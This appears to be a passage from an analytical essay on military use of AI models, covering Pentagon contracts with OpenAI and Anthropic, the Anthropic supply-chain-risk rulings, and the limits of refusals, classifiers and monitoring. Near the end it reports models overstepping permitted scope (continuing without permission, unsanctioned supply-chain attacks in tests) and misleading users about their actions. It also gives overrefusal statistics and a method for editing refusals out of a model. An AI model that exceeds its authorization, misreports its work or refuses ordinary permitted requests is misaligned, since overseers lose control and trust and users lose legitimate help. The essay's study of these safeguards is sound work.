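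The company would have to keep working during the dispute. Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that Pentagon contracts under the standard rules must include a clause requiring the contractor to "proceed diligently" until the dispute is resolved. A contractor that stopped anyway would probably be in material breach itself. It would also damage its past-performance record, which officials consult when they award new contracts. Trope gives the example of Google, where over 3,000 employees signed a letter demanding that the company cancel its work on Project Maven, an early Pentagon program for recognizing objects in drone footage. Google probably had no right to cancel. It finished the contract and didn't seek another Maven contract, and within three years it had won other defense work.

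Winning the claim might not help much either. The board and the court mostly award money and don't normally order the military to stop an activity. If the Pentagon had paid what it owed, OpenAI would struggle to show a financial loss, because the misuse would have harmed the people the drone attacked.

The 2025 prototype deals, however, were "other transaction" agreements rather than ordinary procurement contracts. Congress created this type of agreement so that the Pentagon could work with companies unwilling to accept its usual purchasing rules. Poulson notes in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that these agreements fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for purchases, and that agencies don't have to disclose them on the public spending website. According to The Intercept, the agreement OpenAI signed on 27 February is the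 latest version of its prototype deal.

| | Ordinary procurement contract | Other transaction agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Main source of the terms | Federal Acquisition Regulation | Negotiation between the parties |
| Disputes | Claim to the contracting officer, then a board or court | Whatever procedure the parties wrote, then perhaps a court |
| Work during a dispute | Contractor must normally continue | Depends on the agreement |
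| Vendor's right to leave | Rare | Depends on the agreement |
| Public spending website | Listed | Exempt |

OpenAI's phrase "as with any contract" is therefore misleading about federal contracts in general, but its claim could well be true of this one. The company may have negotiated a right to leave if the Pentagon broke the terms, or to suspend service during a dispute, but the published excerpts contain neither right.

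OpenAI could afford to give up at least this deal. Poulson found in spring 2026 that the Pentagon had committed only about $2 million to the prototype agreement, which had been advertised at $200 million.

Anthropic was in a weaker position because the Pentagon used Claude Gov through other companies' platforms. Those companies had agreed to the usage policy, so Anthropic would probably have had to take any complaint to them rather than to the Pentagon.

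Because OpenAI runs the cloud service, it could also block the squadron's requests or cut off its access the same afternoon, faster than it could pursue a legal claim. If it had misread the situation, it might itself be in breach of the contract, and the interruption might come while troops were in the middle of a mission. In his June memorandum, President Trump told agencies to prevent this kind of interruption.

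### Why victims and the public can't enforce the terms

If the drone hit a clinic, the relatives of the dead couldn't sue for breach of OpenAI's contract, because normally only the parties to a contract, or people they clearly meant to benefit, can enforce it. American courts seldom find that a government contract was meant to give members of the public that right, and foreign civilians in a war zone would have an even harder case.

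Suing over the deaths themselves is hardly easier. People can sue the US government only where Congress allows it, and Congress has excluded claims that arise from combat in wartime or from events abroad. Courts have extended some of this protection to weapons makers. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people after its crew mistook the plane for a fighter. Relatives sued the government and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis air-defense system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected all the claims. A company that supplied a model for ranking targets would probably rely on this ruling.

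That leaves Congress. In a letter dated 6 July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked Hegseth for the full terms agreed with all eight companies on the classified networks, and for any changes either side had proposed. She asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of those companies wording it had refused to offer Anthropic, and whether OpenAI's terms were still those of 28 February. She also asked whether AI helps select targets "at any stage", how the Pentagon checks the results, and how it decides what level of human judgment is "appropriate". She requested a response by 20 July.

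Senator Warren complained that the Pentagon had told Congress almost nothing about the contracts beyond the phrase "lawful operational use", although she had already sent a letter in March. She is right to ask about the terms, since nobody can check compliance with terms they haven't read. One senator can't compel an answer by letter, but a committee could issue a subpoena. Members of Congress can also read classified contracts that the public can't.

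### The designation of Anthropic

Anthropic's lawsuits are about what the government may do to a company that insists on a limit, which is a question any company would have to consider before accusing the Pentagon of a breach. Anthropic never claimed in them that the Pentagon had used Claude for autonomous killing.

The private talks were more cordial than the public dispute. Michael and Amodei exchanged emails and draft clauses between 4 December 2025 and 4 March 2026, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 24 February, Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that their concerns were "understandable". He then threatened two nearly opposite measures if the company didn't allow all lawful uses of Claude by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He would declare the company a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense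 Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires, to obtain Claude without the restrictions.

Trump posted his order against Anthropic at 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this meant that a firm selling boots to the Army couldn't use Claude to answer customer emails.

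The paperwork came afterwards. On 2 March, Michael wrote a four-page memo warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He said the risk had grown when the company insisted on terms stricter than the law, demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain", and became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

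Hegseth had used two statutes, and challenges to designations under them go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. One, before Judge Lin in San Francisco, challenged the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and the two social media orders. The other, in the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), challenged the designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713.

### Judge Lin's ruling

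Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She relied mainly on the First Amendment, which bars the government from punishing people for protected speech. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the punishment would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the punishment. The government could still win by proving that it would have taken the same measures if Anthropic had not spoken.

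The government argued that it acted because of Anthropic's position in the negotiations, not its public statements. The timing gives this some support, since Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei's statement of 26 February and carried out the threat when the contract deadline expired. But Amodei had already criticized AI surveillance and autonomous weapons in a January essay and a newspaper interview. The red lines had also been in force for about two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Lin found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record until the dispute became public. Her conclusion seems right, since Hegseth also condemned the company's "arrogance" and "rhetoric" as he punished it.

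The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also held that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment by giving Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand. It held that the ban on all business with Anthropic went beyond what § 3252 allows, and that the company didn't fit the statute's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns an "adversary" who may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Judge Lin found the designation arbitrary as well. The government didn't rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company couldn't access, alter or shut down Claude once the Pentagon had it, and conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

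Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers. Lin also stressed that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier, and her earlier injunction had not required it to keep using Claude.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The case in Washington had the opposite result. In April a panel of three judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a fairly contained financial harm to one company against judicial management of how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

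The majority based its decision on what Anthropic builds into its models. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that the company might design Claude to refuse national security work that the department considered both necessary and permitted by contract (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). He had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but thought they were irrelevant.

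That reading depends on the words "otherwise manipulate" in § 4713. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to Anthropic's petition for a rehearing, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The majority also excused the Pentagon's procedural lapses because, it reasoned, hearing from Anthropic first wouldn't have changed Hegseth's mind.

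Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the statute doesn't reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her reading is more natural. In a list that begins with sabotage, "manipulate" suggests something underhand, and if it only meant arranging and controlling a product's design, it would cover every software company. The majority's reading has one practical argument for it, since a system that fails in battle is just as useless if its designer was honest, but the Pentagon can deal with an honest designer by buying from somebody else.

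The two rulings are compatible because they concern different statutes, and the D.C. Circuit's majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. The Pentagon may therefore remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but Hegseth's ban on all other business with Anthropic remains unlawful.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, San Francisco | Blocks both social media orders and the § 3252 designation provisionally |
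| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refuses to suspend the § 4713 designation |
| 27 August | District court, San Francisco | Strikes down the § 3252 designation and the wider ban on business |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the § 4713 designation, 2–1 |

The government had appealed Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case it had lost. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed this request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance. Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

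### What this means for other companies

Neither court gave a vendor the right to have its limits included in a contract. The Pentagon may refuse them and buy elsewhere, and Anthropic never disputed that. Lin's ruling protects a company's freedom to argue for its limits in public without losing all its other customers as punishment. Neither court decided what happens if the Pentagon accepts a limit and then breaks it.

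The D.C. Circuit's ruling creates a risk for OpenAI. In Lin's court, the government largely dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, and argued instead that the company might secretly alter a model before delivering it. OpenAI has more control than that, since it says it runs its safeguards while the Pentagon is using the model. If building restrictions into a model can make a company a supply chain risk, OpenAI's safeguards could count against it more than Anthropic's did. The Pentagon accepted OpenAI's safeguards and has shown no sign of wanting to designate the company. But Katsas's test depends on what the department "deems" authorized, so OpenAI would be at risk of designation if it blocked something the Pentagon thought the contract allowed.

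It is harder to say how much a designation would hurt a company. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cost it half or more of its Pentagon-related revenue and several billion dollars in 2026, and that over 100 corporate customers had contacted it in alarm. Yet Poulson cites a Financial Times report that its projected annual revenue had more than doubled between the end of 2025 and early March, to $19 billion. A company growing that fast can survive a fight with the Pentagon, but a small supplier with one big defense contract probably couldn't, so it would have a strong reason to overlook a breach.

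### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon argues that law and elected officials should decide how the military fights, and that no vendor should be able to halt an operation. Its reason is that voters can remove a president and Congress can cut a budget, but neither can remove the head of an AI company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

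However, the Pentagon has to agree to any limit in a contract, so the company isn't imposing it on the elected government. The Pentagon used Claude under such limits for about two years. The argument also assumes that existing law sets enough limits. Warren points out that no statute prohibits lethal autonomous weapons, and the department can rewrite its own directive. Until Congress acts, leaving the matter to the law therefore means leaving most of it to the Pentagon.

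The worry about halting an operation is more serious. Anthropic had no switch that could turn Claude off. But Michael testified in a written declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December, the company's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them "in real time" for permission to cross a red line. Lin treated this as an offer to make exceptions rather than a demand to approve operations. The difference would matter little to a commander facing incoming missiles. If Michael's account is accurate, he was right to reject the idea, because a company in San Francisco can't judge an emergency it knows about only from a phone call.

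Refusals can also disrupt work without anyone intending it. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. A pilot can't wait for a fix the way a disease researcher can. This is a good reason to test a model's refusals before relying on it, but not to single out Anthropic, since any model may refuse unexpectedly. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao, who joined Katsas's majority, called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, a description that also fits every language model the Pentagon has bought since.

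Companies reply that they know where their models fail. In an email of 15 January, Amodei told Michael that Anthropic's proposals came from its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from second-guessing military expertise. This is a good argument for warning the Pentagon and for keeping a model out of jobs it does badly, but a weaker one for a permanent veto. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model themselves before using it, and Anthropic can't see how it performs afterwards, so the Pentagon may come to know more than the company about the model's errors in military work. Knowledge of failures also doesn't explain the red line on mass surveillance, which would be more alarming if Claude did it well.

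The companies' other argument is that they may choose what they sell. A company can refuse to supply a product for a particular use without proving that the product would fail. It keeps that freedom when it sells to the government, unless the government uses emergency powers such as the Defense Production Act. The freedom is harder to defend when a supplier has no rivals, because its private choice then determines what the country's military can do. Anthropic was close to that position on classified networks in 2025, but eight other companies are now cleared for those networks, so the Pentagon can buy from one of them instead.

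Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that it is worrying to see private corporations make decisions in warfare "that are ultimately state obligations". She meant both their models' targeting recommendations and the guardrails on those models. Her objection therefore also applies to the Pentagon if it rejects corporate vetoes but lets a company's model rank its targets.

She is right that a state can't pass its duties under the law of war to a supplier, but a supplier that adds a limit doesn't relieve the state of any duty. The danger she describes arises if officials stop checking targets themselves because they trust the company's filter to catch unlawful ones, or if Congress puts off legislating because OpenAI has promised red lines.

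All three arguments are compatible with limits that a company sets before the sale. Commanders would know about them when they plan, nobody would have to phone the company, and the state would keep all its duties. The company's right to leave should also be settled before the sale, with enough notice for the troops to switch to something else. Amodei's offer to help the Pentagon change suppliers was a reasonable example to follow. The drawback is that the notice period might last for months, and until it ended the squadron could keep using the model to choose targets, unless the model refused.

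## What the technical safeguards are and how reliable they are

Several safeguards apply when the drone squadron asks the model to choose targets. OpenAI has trained the model to decline some requests, and the model also has standing instructions. Classifiers check its inputs and outputs. Monitoring is used to find patterns over days or weeks, and staff with security clearances can follow up on anything unusual. OpenAI can also change the model or stop supplying it.

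Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in the *International AI Safety Report* that such safeguards are useful but don't reliably prevent harmful behavior in every setting, so a system may need several at once. Extra layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If two safeguards each miss one forbidden request in ten, together they miss one in 100 if their mistakes are unrelated, but still one in ten if the same requests fool both. (People can get around all of these safeguards some of the time, and attacks on them still succeed fairly often, although less often than they used to.)

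Bengio and colleagues also warn that there is little evidence on how well safeguards work across real-world uses, and that developers vary widely in how much they disclose. Outsiders know even less about safeguards on classified networks, so nearly all the public numbers come from civilian products and laboratory tests.

### Training a model to refuse

After a model has learned from a large body of text, its developer trains it further on examples and human ratings. If raters consistently prefer a polite refusal over instructions for making a bomb, the model becomes more likely to refuse similar requests. This training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so every copy of the model has the tendency to refuse, and there is no separate program that someone could switch off to remove it.

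Training a model to refuse certain requests only makes it tend to refuse them. The model generalizes from its training examples and may respond wrongly to a request unlike any of them. Developers cannot write a rule such as "do not direct autonomous weapons" into its parameters.

OpenAI does this training itself and says it won't give the Pentagon models that lack it. The Pentagon could train the refusals away if it had its own copy of the parameters or a developer willing to do the work. The disputed "minimal refusal rates" document would have required OpenAI to do that work.

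### How often models refuse soldiers

FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues at EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds military models, tested how often models decline legitimate military questions (*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, 2026). US Army veterans, led by one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions that soldiers commonly ask and that a model might classify as unsafe. The researchers put these questions to 31 public models and three military ones, and used another model to sort the responses.

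| Model | Answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 1.8% | 98.2% |
| OpenAI GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.2% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 54.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% |
| EdgeRunner 20B, tuned for military tasks | 3.0% | 96.7% |
| EdgeRunner 20B, after editing to reduce refusals | 69.5% | 29.0% |

(In the remaining cases the model gave an evasive answer, said it lacked the information or returned nothing.)

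The veterans picked questions that were likely to trigger refusals, so GPT-5.2's 95% refusal rate can't be applied to everything a soldier asks in a day. The researchers also tested the public version, not whatever OpenAI supplies to the Pentagon, and their employer benefits if general-purpose models look unsuitable for soldiers. Still, if the questions are as ordinary as the veterans say, a model that answers 4% of them isn't much use to an army. OpenAI has said that it is unwilling to remove "key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national security work. It could keep those safeguards and still make a model that answers far more of these questions, provided it doesn't count every refusal to discuss violence as a key safeguard.

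EdgeRunner built its 20-billion-parameter model by tuning one of OpenAI's downloadable models for military work. The tuning barely affected refusals. The original model refused 97.0% of the test questions, and the tuned version refused 96.7%. FitzGerald and colleagues then edited the model's parameters specifically to reduce refusals. The share of questions answered rose by 66.5 percentage points, while scores on other military tests fell by an average of 2%.

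Going further reduced performance much more. A version that answered 93% of the questions did about 14% worse on the military tests and 5.6% worse on general ones. Its score on questions about the C-130 transport plane dropped by 24%. The researchers found no pattern in the new mistakes, except that the model's reasoning was wrong more often.

Some of this damage probably comes from the method, since editing a finished model is cruder than training it differently from the start. FitzGerald and colleagues recommend training it differently, leaving out only the safety training that stops soldiers from doing their jobs. Their results leave open the possibility that a developer could make a model that answers soldiers and still works well, but they show that a customer who removes refusals afterward may get a worse model, perhaps without noticing where it has become worse.

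A second study, *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict the first. It tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on the law of war, the rules of engagement and the Pentagon's ethics regulation. One question is about what limits an attack likely to kill 15 civilians. No model refused more than 1.7% of the questions.

The refusal rates differ mostly because the studies asked different questions, so a rate means little without the list of questions used. Johns and colleagues reviewed theirs by hand to remove violence, so that models wouldn't refuse just because of alarming words, while the veterans looked for questions that models would refuse. DeepSeek R1, which appears in both studies, refused questions in nine of ARMOR's 12 categories but answered more of the veterans' questions than any other general-purpose model did.

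Neither study includes requests that a model should refuse. GPT-5.2 could decline 95% of the veterans' questions and still help the squadron's drone choose targets if the request arrived as a table of coordinates. A useful test would include both requests that a model should refuse and requests that it should answer. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports such a test in biology, in which models handled genetic sequences, some of them for toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of the toxin sequences but also 37.6% of the harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% of the toxin sequences and 6.6% of the harmless ones. Most laboratories would prefer Opus because it interrupted far less legitimate work while refusing only slightly fewer toxin sequences.

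A military version of the test could use pairs of requests that differ in one respect, such as whether an officer or the model picks the vehicle to attack. The results would be much more informative about OpenAI's red line than an overall refusal rate would.

### Standing instructions

The developer of an application built on a model can give the model system instructions, which it receives before the user's first request. These might tell the model to help officers compare sites but never to send target coordinates to a weapon. The instructions are easy to change because the model doesn't have to be retrained. But the model processes them as more text, so they influence its behavior but don't make any action impossible.

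Programmers who use AI agents to write code face a similar problem. They often put security rules, such as a ban on opening a file of passwords, in an instruction file. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) checked how many such rules matched a built-in control that would block the action whatever the model did. By the strict standard of human reviewers, only 4.4% did. For the rest, the programmer was relying on the model to comply.

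In the squadron, too, an instruction not to send coordinates to the drone would be a weaker safeguard than a connection that can't carry them.

On a classified network, a contractor or a military software team may write the model's instructions, rather than the model's developer. A developer that runs the service can add its own instructions. If the customer writes them all, someone can delete a rule in a few seconds, and the developer may never find out.

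### Classifiers

A classifier is a separate model that reads a request, a response or both, and estimates how likely they are to belong to a forbidden category. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system blocks the exchange or flags it for a person to review. A lower threshold catches more forbidden requests but causes more false alarms.

A classifier is separate from the main model, so a company can improve it in days without retraining anything else, and whoever runs it can switch it off. FitzGerald and colleagues got blank responses from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 12.8% of the veterans' questions, probably because of filters like these. They say a military customer could presumably have the filters removed fairly easily.

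OpenAI says it runs and updates the classifiers itself on the Pentagon's classified cloud. If the Pentagon ran them, it could raise the threshold until they flagged almost nothing, and OpenAI wouldn't see any flags that remained. Anthropic was in a similar position with the monitoring program on Claude Gov.

The best published figures for a working system come from Anthropic's civilian service. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes classifiers that look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that uses more. In one version, about 10% of the traffic reached the second classifier.

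Anthropic ran the final system in the background on real traffic, where it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Some of those flags may have been correct, so false alarms made up at most 0.05% of the traffic. The previous generation had refused 0.38% of exchanges.

How much the system catches is harder to express as a percentage. Testers spent over 1,700 hours trying to defeat it, and none found a way to get answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. This is a strong result, but Cunningham and colleagues say that no defense is perfectly robust. Their classifiers also look for dangerous scientific knowledge, which is easier to recognize in a text than a breach of OpenAI's red line on weapons.

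The false-alarm rate probably wouldn't carry over to military work either. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes the earlier system, reports false alarms on 1.50% of questions from a general chemistry test but on 26.05% from a much harder one. Larger classifiers did better, so the problem may shrink over time. Two other text classifiers, tested in *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), blocked harmful requests more often than ordinary harmless ones, by 87 and 80 percentage points. The gaps fell to 22 and 71 points when the harmless requests were deliberately hard to tell from harmful ones.

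Almost everything a targeting staff writes would be a hard case for a classifier, because its members routinely write about strikes, weapons and casualties, and nearly all of it is permitted. A classifier that has learned to react to violent language would flag much of their work, while one that has learned to ignore such language might miss the rare use that is prohibited.

### Ten forbidden requests in a million

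Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if forbidden requests are rare. As an illustration, suppose a classified network handles one million requests a day and ten of them cross a red line. Suppose also that the classifier detects 99% of forbidden requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of permitted ones.

Suppose a classifier screens one million requests a day, ten of which are forbidden. If it catches 99% of the forbidden requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it will raise about ten correct alarms and 1,000 false ones on an average day. Only about one alarm in 100 would be genuine.

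More generally, let *p* be the share of requests that are forbidden, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are genuine is

*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is tiny, this share depends mostly on the ratio of *p* to the false-alarm rate *f*. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would hardly change the share, but halving *f* would nearly double it.

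The next table uses the same invented traffic and detection rate, but with false-alarm rates suggested by the studies of Anthropic's classifiers. The last column is based on an assumed five minutes of a reviewer's time per alarm.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Genuine alarms | Hours of review a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (Anthropic's newer system) | 500 | 1 in 52 | 42 |
| 0.1% (the example) | 1,000 | 1 in 102 | 84 |
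| 0.38% (Anthropic's earlier system) | 3,800 | 1 in 385 | 317 |
| 1.5% (general chemistry test) | 15,000 | 1 in 1,500 | 1,250 |
| 26% (hard chemistry test) | 260,000 | 1 in 26,000 | 21,700 |

Nobody outside the companies and the Pentagon knows which row comes closest to the truth for military traffic.

If the classifier in the example blocks everything it flags, it will block about 1,000 legitimate requests a day to stop ten forbidden ones. That may be a fair tradeoff if each of the ten would have let a machine choose whom to kill, but it is a terrible one if most are minor breaches and some of the legitimate requests come from troops under fire.

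If the classifier flags requests but still lets them through, no user is refused an answer, but people have to check about 1,010 alarms a day. At five minutes each, that would take 11 people with the right clearances working eight-hour shifts. They would dismiss about 100 alarms for each one they upheld, so they could easily start dismissing alarms out of habit. They would also reach many of the genuine alarms only after the drone had attacked.

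A second, more careful classifier could reduce the reviewers' load. If it threw out 95% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the true ones, the reviewers would see about 50 false alarms and nine true ones a day, which two people could handle comfortably. This would work only if the second classifier were good at the cases the first got wrong.

### When a refusal costs lives

The military objects that a wrong refusal can also kill people. FitzGerald and colleagues argue that a model "must not refuse" a legitimate question, because soldiers need accurate information in dangerous situations where time is short. Soldiers also have to understand terrorist tactics to defend themselves. If a patrol asks what a certain type of roadside bomb looks like and the model declines because the question is about bombs, someone could lose a leg or die.

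Refusals can also harm civilians. An officer reviewing a ranked list of possible targets might ask a model whether the vehicles at one site look more like ambulances than troop carriers. If the model won't discuss targets, she loses a check that might have saved a clinic. Johns and colleagues found few refusals, but these tended to concern high-stakes matters, such as when troops may open fire and how they must treat detainees. Words like "engage" and "hostile intent" seem to have triggered some of them.

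This is a convincing argument against refusing whole subjects. It is much weaker against refusing to pick a drone's targets, because OpenAI's red line forbids a particular use of the model and still lets officers ask about bombs, ambulances or the law. An officer can also see when the model has refused and ask a colleague instead, whereas she may not notice that it has given her the wrong target.

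That helps only if she has time and a colleague to ask. During training, units would therefore need to find out which requests fail and keep another way of doing those tasks. Units couldn't prepare this way if a model's refusals changed from week to week, even if each change made the model safer on average.

### Monitoring and cleared staff

Monitoring analyzes many requests together, which partly solves the problem of rare events. Suppose, again for illustration, that the million daily requests come from 10,000 accounts, each making 100. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, an account sets off a false alarm once every ten days on average. If all ten forbidden requests come from the squadron, its account sets off about ten alarms in one day and stands out from the others.

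The calculation assumes that false alarms are spread evenly, and they probably wouldn't be. A targeting staff might set off dozens a day through legitimate work. An analyst would have to know what similar units normally do and compare the squadron with them.

Monitoring is also slow compared with a weapon. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent that should have been working offline during training reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A loitering munition with a 30-minute limit would have finished its mission long before the run was stopped. OpenAI was also using its own computers and needed no one else's permission to stop the run.

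On a classified network, someone with a security clearance has to interpret the alerts. Besides cleared engineers, OpenAI promises that cleared safety and alignment researchers, who study whether models do what people intend, will stay "in the loop" and help improve the systems over time. An engineer who knows the squadron might recognize whether a strange series of requests is a maintenance test. But OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify how many of these employees there will be or which logs they can read. A few people can't watch a million requests a day, so their usefulness depends on good alerts and on users telling them what they are building.

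If the Pentagon did the monitoring alone, it could check the model's logs against military records that OpenAI can't see. But the monitors would be investigating colleagues, perhaps for something their superiors wanted done, and OpenAI would learn only what the monitors chose to pass on. It would be better if both could read the logs, with the Pentagon checking them against military records and OpenAI reviewing them from outside the chain of command.

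### Changing a model or holding it back

A developer that hosts its own model can fix a fault for every user at once, return to an earlier version or withdraw the model. Once it has handed over the parameters, it can only offer a new version and hope the customer installs it. Bengio and colleagues make this point about models that anyone can download, which nobody can recall once copies have spread. A copy on a military network is different because a contract can require updates and there are fewer copies to track, but the developer would still depend on the customer's cooperation.

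The Pentagon has a good reason to want control over updates. A new version might refuse a task that the old one did well, and a unit could discover this in the middle of an operation. Tests of the old version wouldn't show how the new one behaves, so the military may get a model it hasn't tested if the developer controls updates. But military control may leave a known fault in use for months. Requiring notice and a testing period before each update, except when it fixes a dangerous fault, would reduce both risks.

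A developer can also decide not to release a model. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's report, describes two ways the model did worse than its predecessor in internal tests. The model continued with tasks without asking the user for permission, at times using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. It also sometimes misled users about what it had or hadn't done.

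In Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had to balance keeping models within scope against "avoiding laziness", where laziness means giving up when a task gets difficult. She said GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy but hadn't "quite" met the bar on scope and authorization.

OpenAI meant the model for ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, and none of this was a military test. The press reports also don't include how often the model overstepped its limits. Its failures therefore provide no error rate for targeting work and don't show that the models already on classified networks behave the same way. The decision does show that OpenAI was willing to give up a release it had planned for the following month. The failures also show that a newer, more capable model can be worse at respecting limits,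 so a good record for one version is weak evidence about the next.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, has had similar trouble in outside tests. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put it through simulated cybersecurity exercises. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model made an unsanctioned software supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, versus 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs, it did so after the testers had explicitly told it that any target not on their list was out of bounds. It sometimes reasoned that an action was outside the permitted scope but took it anyway, for example on the grounds that it was harmless.

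These tests are evidence against relying on instructions alone, since the instruction in those runs was about as clear as it could be. They don't show how often the whole set of safeguards would fail, because the institute ran them without OpenAI's standard safeguards and attacked no real targets. It also warned that the model may have behaved differently because it could tell it was in a simulation.

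For an officer who has to answer for a strike, a model that misreports its actions may be even worse than one that exceeds its orders. If the log is accurate, she can find out that the model exceeded its orders, stop using it and warn other units. If the log falsely records that the model asked for permission, she may defend the strike without knowing that no human made the decision.

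## Whether software can tell that a human is responsible

Suppose the squadron's model always reported its actions accurately and its classifiers never misread a sentence. They could still let through a strike for which nobody was properly responsible, because what makes a human responsible mostly happens outside the text they process. As an argument, the difficulty runs like this:

1. Whether a human is responsible for a strike depends on who decides on it, what she knows, how much time she has and whether she has the authority to say no.
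2. A model, or a classifier that runs beside it, receives only the model's inputs and outputs.
3. The same inputs and outputs can occur with or without a responsible human.
4. Therefore no safeguard confined to the model can fully enforce the condition.

To "fully" enforce human responsibility, a safeguard would have to stop every use that lacks a responsible human and allow every use that has one. A model that refused to discuss vehicles would never contribute to an unsupervised strike, but it would also be useless to an officer who does her job properly.

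### One request, two workflows

A reconnaissance drone films twelve vehicles in a valley. A program turns the footage into a table with each vehicle's number, position, likely type, speed and distance from the nearest building. It sends the table to a language model in a data center, with a prompt to rank the vehicles by military importance in a fixed format. The model ranks a missile launcher first. It ranks vehicle 7 fourth because the table lists it as a second launcher, but vehicle 7 is a crane truck parked beside a clinic.

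In one headquarters, the ranking appears on an officer's screen. She opens the footage of each vehicle, notices the crane, removes number 7 from the list and approves three others. Another program sends those three positions to the weapons only after her approval.

In another headquarters, somebody has written a short script that loads the top four positions into four loitering munitions. Nobody looks at the footage, and one munition hits the crane truck.

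The model received the same table and produced the same ranking both times. Models often vary a little between runs, but not because of who reads the result. A classifier that checks the ranking before it leaves the data center sees the same text in both cases, so it must block both or allow both. Blocking stops the script, but it also keeps the ranking from the officer who would have caught the mistake.

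The timing makes this worse, because the classifier runs before the officer opens the footage. Even in the good workflow, she hasn't yet done the review that makes her responsible, and she might skip it if a phone call interrupts her.

The example resembles reported practice. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, the Pentagon is reportedly using AI to generate hundreds of target recommendations in Iran, locate and prioritize the targets, and evaluate whether the targeting is legal. Adding a legal evaluation to the ranking wouldn't help software tell the two headquarters apart, because the script would discard the evaluation.

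### How much the context gives away

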